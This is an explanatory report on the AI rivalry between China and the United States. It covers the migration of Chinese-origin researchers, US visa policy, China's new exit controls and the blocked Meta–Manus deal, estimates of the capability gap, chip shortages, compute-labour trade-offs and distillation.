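Yang Zhilin studied in both China and the United States before founding Moonshot AI in China in 2023. He finished his first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate in computer science. While there, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, he was the lead author of widely cited papers written with some of the field's most influential researchers. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars and develops the Kimi models.

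Researchers in China could have read Yang's papers even if he had never returned, but his experience of doing the research was harder to copy. Someone who has led successful projects has usually also seen many ideas fail, and papers seldom describe those failures. A founder can pass that experience on to a whole company by choosing whom to hire and which experiments to fund. It is hard to say how much of Moonshot's success comes from what Yang learned at Carnegie Mellon, because he had already trained at one of China's best universities and the company employs many other people.

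Methods have also spread from China to the United States. Moonshot releases its Kimi models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run or modify. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups now build products on Kimi and other Chinese models because they perform well and cost less.

Headcounts can also miss how much a single researcher matters. Only ten of the 100 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group had left for Chinese institutions, but one of them was Yang, who founded the company that built Kimi K2 Thinking. According to CAISI, it was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025.

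### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models were probably between four and nine months behind the best American ones in late 2026. The most recent estimate is from Ahmed (2026), who reported on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Ahmed blamed export controls, China's still-developing chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

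Earlier estimates that compare the two countries directly are similar. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

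The lower estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and a Mozilla report gave the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reports. These figures help estimate China's lag because many of its leading models are open-weight, but they don't directly measure the gap between countries.

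Some of the disagreement comes from how people calculate a gap in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, while the best American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April. The Chinese model is six months behind if the gap is measured from the January model, which it has overtaken, but three months behind if measured from the April model, which it has yet to match. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 150 a little over a month after the January release, which gives a gap of nearly five months. This last method is usually the fairest, though it assumes that progress between releases was steady.

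Gaps expressed as percentages can make the two countries look closer than they are. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the difference in performance had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Stanford HAI had given a similar figure for March, when the leading American model was 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one (Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, gives the details). On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer is

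1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56, or about 56 percent.

People would therefore choose the American model's answer a little more often than the Chinese one's. This advantage can't be converted into a number of months. The 2.7 percent figure means little because the rating scale's starting point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing how often either model won.

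The strongest evidence that China has caught up is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. In a broader ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, it trailed only those two models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that this overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

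Kimi K3 did much worse on computer security. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' testing institutes asked models to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 known software flaws, the leading American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

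The institutes used only a few tests, so their results can't show how Kimi K3 compares overall. But they suggest that a model can nearly match its American rivals at answering questions and designing web pages while remaining well behind on long technical tasks. All of these comparisons cover only released models. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than these comparisons show.

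## Why researchers move, stay or are kept from leaving

Where AI researchers work depends on choices they make at several points in their careers and on rules that expand or limit those choices. AI agreements might have to last for decades, and if researchers move easily, a count of how many work in each country in the year of signing will soon be out of date. A country outside an agreement can also keep researchers who would rather leave if its government is able to restrict their movement.

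A Chinese-origin researcher typically chooses where to take a first degree, where to go to graduate school, where to take a first job, and whether to move back to China later. Different policies affect each choice.

### From first degree to first job

Chinese education policy has the most influence during the first degree, because it determines how many places universities offer and how good the teaching is. American visa rules start to matter at graduate school, which is when Chinese-origin researchers usually arrive in the United States. Most who came for a doctorate used to settle there, and Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-term stay rate at around 90 percent.

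Since June 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred some of these students from entering the United States. It applies to Chinese citizens seeking a student or exchange visa for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the use of civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The US government doesn't publish a list of the organisations, so an applicant from a university with military ties may not know whether the ban applies until a consular officer decides.

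The Carnegie Endowment says tighter visa rules, such as the proclamation, help explain why more graduates stay in China. A delayed effect is plausible because a doctorate takes about five years. Many students with papers at NeurIPS 2022 had started before the rule existed, while most of those at NeurIPS 2025 had applied after it. But China's retention rate had already risen from 34 to 57 percent between 2019 and 2022, too early for the proclamation to have had much effect. Visa delays that began in 2018, the pandemic and better jobs in China probably explain more of that first rise.

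American policy has also been hard to predict. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Someone choosing a five-year doctorate has to guess which policy will hold.

Most foreign graduates who take a job in the United States eventually need an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Companies compete for a limited number each year through a lottery, while universities are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications, at first for one year. Officials later explained that it applied mainly to people hired from abroad, so a company could usually avoid the fee if it hired a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford, but would have to pay it for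 a researcher recruited in Beijing. In December 2025 the government also adopted a rule that favours higher-paid jobs in the lottery, which should help the largest AI companies more than small start-ups because they pay very well. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reported in October that the Trump administration had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

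### Who stayed and who left

The best evidence on what happens after the first job comes from the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share that stayed is probably between 80 and 94 percent. If the departures were spread evenly, a little over 2 percent left each year.

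Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdocs. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven technology giants, such as Google, Nvidia and Meta. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies (one of them is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI), two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities.

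China's retention rate could climb from 57 to 69 percent while so many of the 100 stayed in the United States, because the two figures describe different people. The 100 had already moved to the United States by 2019, and many had jobs and homes there. The 2025 retention rate covers everyone with a Chinese first degree who had a paper at that year's conference, including people who were still undergraduates in 2019. It can rise sharply without anyone leaving the United States if a larger share of young graduates never go.

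Sheehan and Zhuang draw the same conclusion, although they describe their data on new arrivals as limited. They also warn that the United States may be losing its ability to attract Chinese researchers. A smaller share of Chinese researchers now leave China, but the total number abroad has grown. In 2022, 46 percent of NeurIPS authors had first degrees from China and 43 percent of those worked outside China, so Chinese-origin researchers working abroad made up about 20 percent of all authors. In 2025 they made up about 18 percent. Since the conference had roughly twice as many authors in 2025, their number rose from at most about 2,500 to about 4,500.

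Many AI researchers with a first degree from China are in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that their share of US-based researchers rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The United States was drawing a smaller proportion of these researchers, but there were many more of them.

### Net gains and the 30 to 1 ratio

The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These sound like moves during a single year. In fact they appear to compare where people took their first degrees with where they worked in 2025, no matter when they moved. The published shares of the 10,280 authors in the sample give almost the same numbers. For the United States, 34.2 percent worked there and 13 percent had studied there:

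(0.342 − 0.13) × 10,280 ≈ 2,180.

For China, 40.6 percent worked there and 57 percent had studied there:

(0.406 − 0.57) × 10,280 ≈ −1,690.

Rounding in the 13 and 57 percent figures can explain the small differences. A professor who left Beijing for a doctorate in 1998 counts the same as a student who left in 2024. China can have a net loss of these researchers and still employ more of them than the United States does, because it educates so many more than it employs.

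People have also misread the report's ratio of 30 to 1 between the two countries. The Carnegie Endowment labels it a balance of "talent flows", but describes the 2022 ratio as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. Like the net figures, the ratio therefore counts people already in place. The Straits Times wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States in 2025, only one "made the opposite journey", which could easily suggest that 30 people moved one way that year for each person who moved the other way.

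Much of the imbalance comes from the number of graduates each country produces. China educated more than four times as many of these researchers as the United States did, so the ratio would be above 4 to 1 even if graduates of both countries were equally likely to move to the other. Adjusting for this,

30 × 13/57 ≈ 7,

so a Chinese-origin researcher was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin researcher was to work in China.

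The fall from 46 to 30 since 2022 may not mean much. MacroPolo's 2022 sample had 867 people, of whom about 170 were Chinese-origin researchers working outside China. Even if all 170 were in the United States, a ratio of 46 to 1 means there were at most three American-origin researchers in China. If there were three, and 138 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, one more American-origin researcher in China would have lowered the ratio to about 35 to 1.

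### The China Initiative

Criminal investigations gave some established researchers a reason to leave the United States. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. Many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese funding or jobs rather than stolen secrets, and prosecutors dropped several of them, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 cases in December 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were outside the United States or still awaiting trial.

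The effect on scientists went well beyond the people charged. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had taken and searched their devices or those of friends and colleagues. *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities and found that about 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. It also tracked moves through the addresses on published papers and found a steady increase in scientists returning from the United States to China.

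That study covers all of science, and thinking about leaving is very different from leaving. AI researchers may have been less likely to go than chemists or biologists because American companies were offering them very high salaries. Professors worried about federal grants could also move to a company and stop applying for them. Many of the 87 who stayed did move from universities to companies, though Sheehan and Zhuang don't say how many moved because of worries about grants.

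The rise in returns also can't all be due to the China Initiative, because the pandemic and rapid growth in Chinese research happened at the same time. Ten years ago, China had few places to do leading AI research. By 2025, Chinese researchers could do it there in their first language, near their families.

### China's recruitment programmes

China's government has also paid researchers to return. Its best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered salaries, laboratories and research money, mostly to Chinese scientists working abroad. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) studied the branch for younger scientists in Science. They found that before returning, the recruits were good but generally not the very best of their generation. After returning, the recruits published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had larger teams and more funding.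 The programme covered many fields, and the results may differ for AI because companies compete so hard for the same people.

More recently China has tried to attract foreigners as well. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. According to The Straits Times, the government also offers large research grants and has made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority, but still struggles to hire foreign AI researchers.

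Few elite foreign AI researchers worked in China before the K visa. In the Carnegie Endowment's NeurIPS sample, roughly 125 elite researchers in China had a foreign first degree, and some of them are probably Chinese citizens who went abroad to study at 18 and came back. The visa could not have changed the 2025 figures, because researchers had submitted their papers months before it existed, so a fair test of its effect will need later data.

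Foreigners considering a job in China may also worry about being unable to leave. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, in The New Indian Express, 2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, pointed to reports of exit bans on foreign nationals.

### The text of China's exit rules

China now also uses exit controls, which are rules that forbid a person to travel abroad or require permission first. The evidence about them consists of a published regulation and news reports based on anonymous sources. The reports describe a system that isn't in the regulation, though people often discuss the two together.

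The State Council, China's cabinet, published its rules on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) gives the full text. Article 4 lets the authorities stop three groups of Chinese citizens from leaving:

- people who have served a period of detention for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud
- people who broke the law abroad in ways that harmed national security or interests
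- people who violate export controls or rules on technology trade in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security

The technology clause matters most for AI researchers. The commerce ministry or another central government department can impose the ban, and the text does not require a conviction first. The clause sets no time limit, whereas bans on the other two groups last between six months and three years.

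Under Article 6, the authorities must normally tell people in writing why they can't leave, on what legal basis, and how to challenge the decision. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could learn of the ban only at the airport.

The rules contain nothing about AI, about relatives, or about company staff needing permission before a trip. They also cover many unrelated matters, such as travel warnings and the registration of visa agents. Xinhua's English announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), described the travel warnings in some detail but referred to the exit bans only in a phrase about refining "restrictive measures".

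Chinese officials say that outsiders have exaggerated the rules. In the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), the National Immigration Administration said that tourism, study and business trips would continue as before. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University added that the technology clause applies only if a person has broken a rule and the conduct may also endanger security. The professor is right about the wording, because both security clauses require some unlawful conduct. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese centre on trade security, reads Article 4 too broadly, as a basis for bans whenever national security might be at risk.

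The protection this gives depends on how easy the underlying rules are to break. China's main regulation on technology trade, the State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), counts any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation as an export. This covers trade secrets and technical services as well as patents. Exports are allowed unless another rule restricts them, and the government keeps a list of technologies that no one may export and a much longer list of restricted ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, that the catalogue doesn't explain how officials decide whether to allow an export of a restricted technology.

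Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company spends a week advising a foreign partner on how to train a model. If officials think the advice includes a restricted technology, they could treat the visit as an unlicensed export and the engineer as a security risk. Critics worry about this discretion. In AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown, warned that because officials define national security so broadly, people could easily be barred from leaving without even the basic procedural protections in the text. Chong told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its powers only from actual cases.

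Exit bans were already common in China. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), an article from Canada's Globe and Mail, reports that the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing such bans in 2025, a tenfold increase in five years. The count reveals little about AI researchers, because it covers court cases of all kinds and would not include a ban that a ministry imposed on its own authority.

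### Reports of travel approval

The reports about AI companies come mainly from Bloomberg, which cited anonymous sources. In May 2026 it reported that the Chinese authorities had restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, by requiring them to get official approval before going abroad. The restrictions began early in 2026, months before the State Council's rules, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

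In a second report, on 28 September, Bloomberg said that some executives at AI and chip companies whose work the government considers vital to national security had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that officials had already told several specialists about the requirement, and others said that the government planned to add more people over time. Citing the same report, 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？* on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, adds that the measures don't ban all travel by the people affected and that it is unclear whether they cover every restricted person's family.

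China has long required executives at state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics to get approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg reports that the government is now applying such limits to people at private companies, which employ much of China's AI talent.

The reports are credible, since Bloomberg had several sources and the practice resembles existing controls on state employees. But they leave out how many people need permission and how often officials refuse it, so the effect is hard to judge. Requiring approval for 50 founders and chief scientists would hardly affect where most NeurIPS authors work, while requiring it for every engineer at the main AI companies would affect the choices of thousands of people.

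The Chinese officials' defence of the published rules also doesn't address these reports. Global Times compares the rules to American and Australian laws that let a government refuse someone a passport on security grounds. Those laws involve decisions about individuals, whereas a standing requirement to ask permission applies to people whom nobody accuses of anything, as does one that covers their children.

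Travel approval requirements can't explain why China's retention rate rose to 69 percent, because the reported restrictions began after the NeurIPS 2025 conference. It is unclear whether they will leave China with more researchers or fewer. They will keep some people in China who would otherwise have left, but they may discourage researchers abroad from returning if they fear they could not leave again. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad.

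### The sale of Manus

The authorities' concern grew after the sale of Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet, write reports and do other tasks for users. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In mid-2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), which reproduces a South China Morning Post report. Meta bought the company that December for $2 billion.

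In March 2026, while Chinese regulators were reviewing the deal, the Financial Times reported that China had barred the company's co-founders from leaving the country. CISTEC cites this as an early example of the kind of ban now set out in the State Council's rules. Those rules were still six months from taking effect, so officials evidently already had, or believed they had, the power to stop people from leaving. China's 2013 law on exit and entry allows bans on people who may endanger national security.

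On 27 April China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus. Its one-sentence order prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The order gave no reasons and did not name Meta (ABC News, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*).

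Moving to Singapore had not put Manus beyond China's reach. The American law firm O'Melveny says Chinese regulators may still review a foreign company if its founders, core technology or research operations came from mainland China or keep ties to it. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which the firm takes as a sign that regulators were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than its legal structure.

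Undoing the sale took months. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale, and announced that it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare reversal of a major cross-border technology deal. The three founders were back in control by September, but it was still unclear who would own the company, and Tencent might become its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

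The case shows that moving a company to another country may not remove its founders from the first government's power. It is less clear how much the reported travel ban contributed to Meta's compliance with the order. A government that can stop founders from leaving has strong leverage over a company that needs them, but Meta may have had other reasons to comply. Manus built a product instead of training a frontier model, and China would presumably try at least as hard to stop the sale of a company that does train such models, like DeepSeek.

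### Recruit or exclude?

People in the United States who see Chinese researchers as important to American AI disagree about whether to recruit more of them or keep more out.

Supporters of recruitment point to how many researchers stay. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, almost nine stayed in the United States for every one who went to China. Researchers with Chinese first degrees also make up more than a third of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions, so the country would struggle to replace them. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend more research grants, greater certainty about visas and better teaching in American high schools. Excluding researchers also tends to help China directly. The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom American officials suspected of communist sympathies in the 1950s. After he left for China in 1955, he led its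 missile programme.

Supporters of exclusion argue that researchers can take technology abroad or pass it to others. The stated reason for the 2020 proclamation is that China's authorities use some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect intellectual property. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, a Chinese citizen, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, so even a researcher with no wish to spy could come under pressure. If the reports of controls on relatives' travel are right, those controls would give the government another way to apply pressure.

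They also have a good answer to the 87 percent figure. A stay rate gives a departure like Yang Zhilin's the same weight as any other, and it doesn't measure what researchers who remain in the United States pass on. The 100 researchers made their choice when China had few comparable jobs, so students who arrive today may be more likely to go home.

But keeping Yang out would not have kept his talent from China. He already had a degree from Tsinghua, and without an American visa he would probably have trained somewhere else. Exclusion would have denied China only what he gained from studying at Carnegie Mellon, and if the United States had excluded everyone like him, it would also have lost the 87 who stayed. The case for exclusion therefore depends on how much American training adds to a researcher's abilities, which is probably less than it used to be because Chinese universities have improved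 so much. A researcher turned away in 2026 can also do leading work in China, which was much harder in 2010. Both changes make broad exclusion less attractive as a way to slow China down.

The espionage argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. A doctoral student who publishes everything has few secrets to take, while an engineer at a frontier company may be able to copy model weights or unpublished training methods. Restricting access to those files protects against theft by staff of any nationality, without turning away students. Supporters of exclusion can reply that companies have commercial reasons to trust their staff too much, and that access limits can't stop people from leaving with skills they learned on the job. These are good reasons for careful screening at the most sensitive companies, but much weaker reasons to bar graduate students because of the university they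 attended, especially since the China Initiative showed how easily a broad search for spies can frighten researchers who have done nothing wrong.

China's exit controls make American decisions about students more important. If leading staff at Chinese AI companies need permission to travel, the United States will find it harder to recruit them. It will have a better chance with people who have just finished a first degree and have not yet joined a company, but the 2020 proclamation keeps out graduate students from some Chinese universities.

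## How much researchers matter next to chips and automated research

Visa rules and exit controls affect where researchers work, and export controls affect which chips they can use. China has many elite researchers but too few advanced chips, so its ability to reach the frontier depends partly on how far its researchers can make up for the shortage.

### Controlling chips and controlling people

Taking a researcher from a rival hurts the rival less than it might seem, because knowledge spreads easily. Someone who moves from Beijing to California still leaves behind students, colleagues and papers, whereas a chip can be in only one place at a time.

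Governments and companies can also stockpile chips before a ban takes effect, although the stock loses value as better chips come out. They can't do this with researchers, who retire, change fields and fall behind if they stop working. But a country with good universities produces new researchers every year, and no foreign supplier can stop that.

Satellite images can help outsiders estimate how many chips a country is running, but they can't show how many people inside a data centre know how to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, uses such images to judge how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, which indicates how much power the chips draw. The images also show when a building has started operating, because spinning fans leave coloured streaks.

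### China's shortage of chips

Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a common unit, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts its current capacity at about 7 percent of that of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

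Comparing the largest sites shows how much computing power each country could use for one project in one place. It doesn't measure the whole gap between the countries, since Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent computing power abroad.

Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia's output of AI computing power soon. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory is due to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

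Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI describes the software around them as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

American policy could increase China's computing power much faster than Huawei can. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the export controls. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Changing visa rules could not expand a country's research workforce that quickly.

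### Do new ideas need many chips?

A shortage of chips limits how large a model a country can train, but its effect on the invention of better methods is less obvious. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. All 36 concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

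About half of the innovations could have been made with at most eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a whole model.

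However, Barnett found that the hardware used to develop new algorithms roughly doubled each year, and that the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. Horinger alone already has 81 times that many. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better algorithms in rival countries.

These figures probably understate how much computing power a research programme uses, because they cover only the experiments that the inventors published. If a team tries 20 ideas for each one that works, its total could be 20 times as high. The catalogue also leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI, and everything that happens after pre-training. But Barnett points out that the figures may also overstate how much researchers need, because researchers with few chips would waste less.

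Inventing a method and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. They trained small models of both kinds and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated an advantage of about 350 times.

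They then combined the transformer with other advances made between 2012 and 2023. For a training run of 10^16 calculations, about ten seconds of work for one H100, the advances together cut the computation needed by a factor of about 20. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, the factor was 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this larger gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as models grow.

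Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with the most compute more than others. That is a serious disadvantage for a university with a few chips, but a smaller one for China. Between the two scales, compute rises 1.3 million times and the saving rises 168 times, so the saving grows roughly as compute to the power 0.36. A developer with a fifth of a rival's compute would get a saving smaller by a factor of

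5^0.36 ≈ 1.8.

This is a rough guide, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and frontier models have many thousands of times more.

The transformer, which appears in both studies, shows how their findings fit together. Eight people with one machine could invent it, but most of its value went later to those who could train large models. A country with many researchers and few chips could therefore produce excellent ideas that help its rival more than itself, at least if it publishes them. It might also overlook some of its best ideas, because a method whose advantage appears only at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

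### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists often describe research as combining labour and equipment in a formula like this one:

output = L^a × C^(1−a)

Here L is a country's number of researchers and C is its compute for research, both relative to a rival's. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers matter. Suppose a country has 1.2 times as many researchers as its rival and 0.2 times as much compute. The first figure is about China's ratio to the United States among NeurIPS authors in 2025, and the second is only illustrative.

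| Weight on researchers (a) | Output relative to rival | Researchers needed to match rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 625 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 5 times as many |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.5 times as many |

A modest lead in researchers nearly makes up for a large shortage of chips if researchers matter much more than compute, but no realistic number of researchers can make up for the shortage if compute matters more.

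Nobody knows the right value of a for frontier AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7 for cognitive labour in research generally, because about 70 percent of spending on research and development goes to labour. With that value, the country's output would be 0.70 of its rival's. But AI companies spend unusually heavily on equipment, so the weight on researchers in AI is probably lower.

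The formula also makes an assumption about how easily people can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. A value of 1 gives the formula above. Higher values mean people and compute can replace each other more easily, and 0 means they can't replace each other at all.

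Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so people and compute looked like good substitutes. Their second model assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its latest AI model. These experiments became more expensive as AI models grew. Under this assumption, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

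Under the first estimate, with people and compute weighted equally, the example country would produce about 62% of its rival's output. Under the second, it would produce 20% if it was trying to build models as large as its rival's.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much compute as training. In a later essay, Ho and Whitfill wrote that the debate rests on evidence "shakier than most people realize" and called for experiments.

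Even with perfect data, the formula would treat all researchers as equally good and assume that they all work on frontier AI, though not all NeurIPS authors do. It also leaves out the chips that companies need to train the finished model and serve customers. Its output is a rate of progress, so a country at 0.49 would keep falling further behind unless it could learn from its rival's work.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of good engineering making up for a lack of chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), its training took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also excludes earlier experiments. Llama was also easy to beat on efficiency because Meta chose a design that uses every part of the network for every word. Even so, a difference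 this large is hard to explain without very capable engineers. DeepSeek's chief executive still saw chips as the company's main constraint, saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### How much does China owe to distillation?

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation. They train on the answers of a stronger American model and so avoid much of the trial and error that produced it.

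Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents on distillation (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters also found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

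People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account supports tighter restrictions and the other account credits Chinese engineers.

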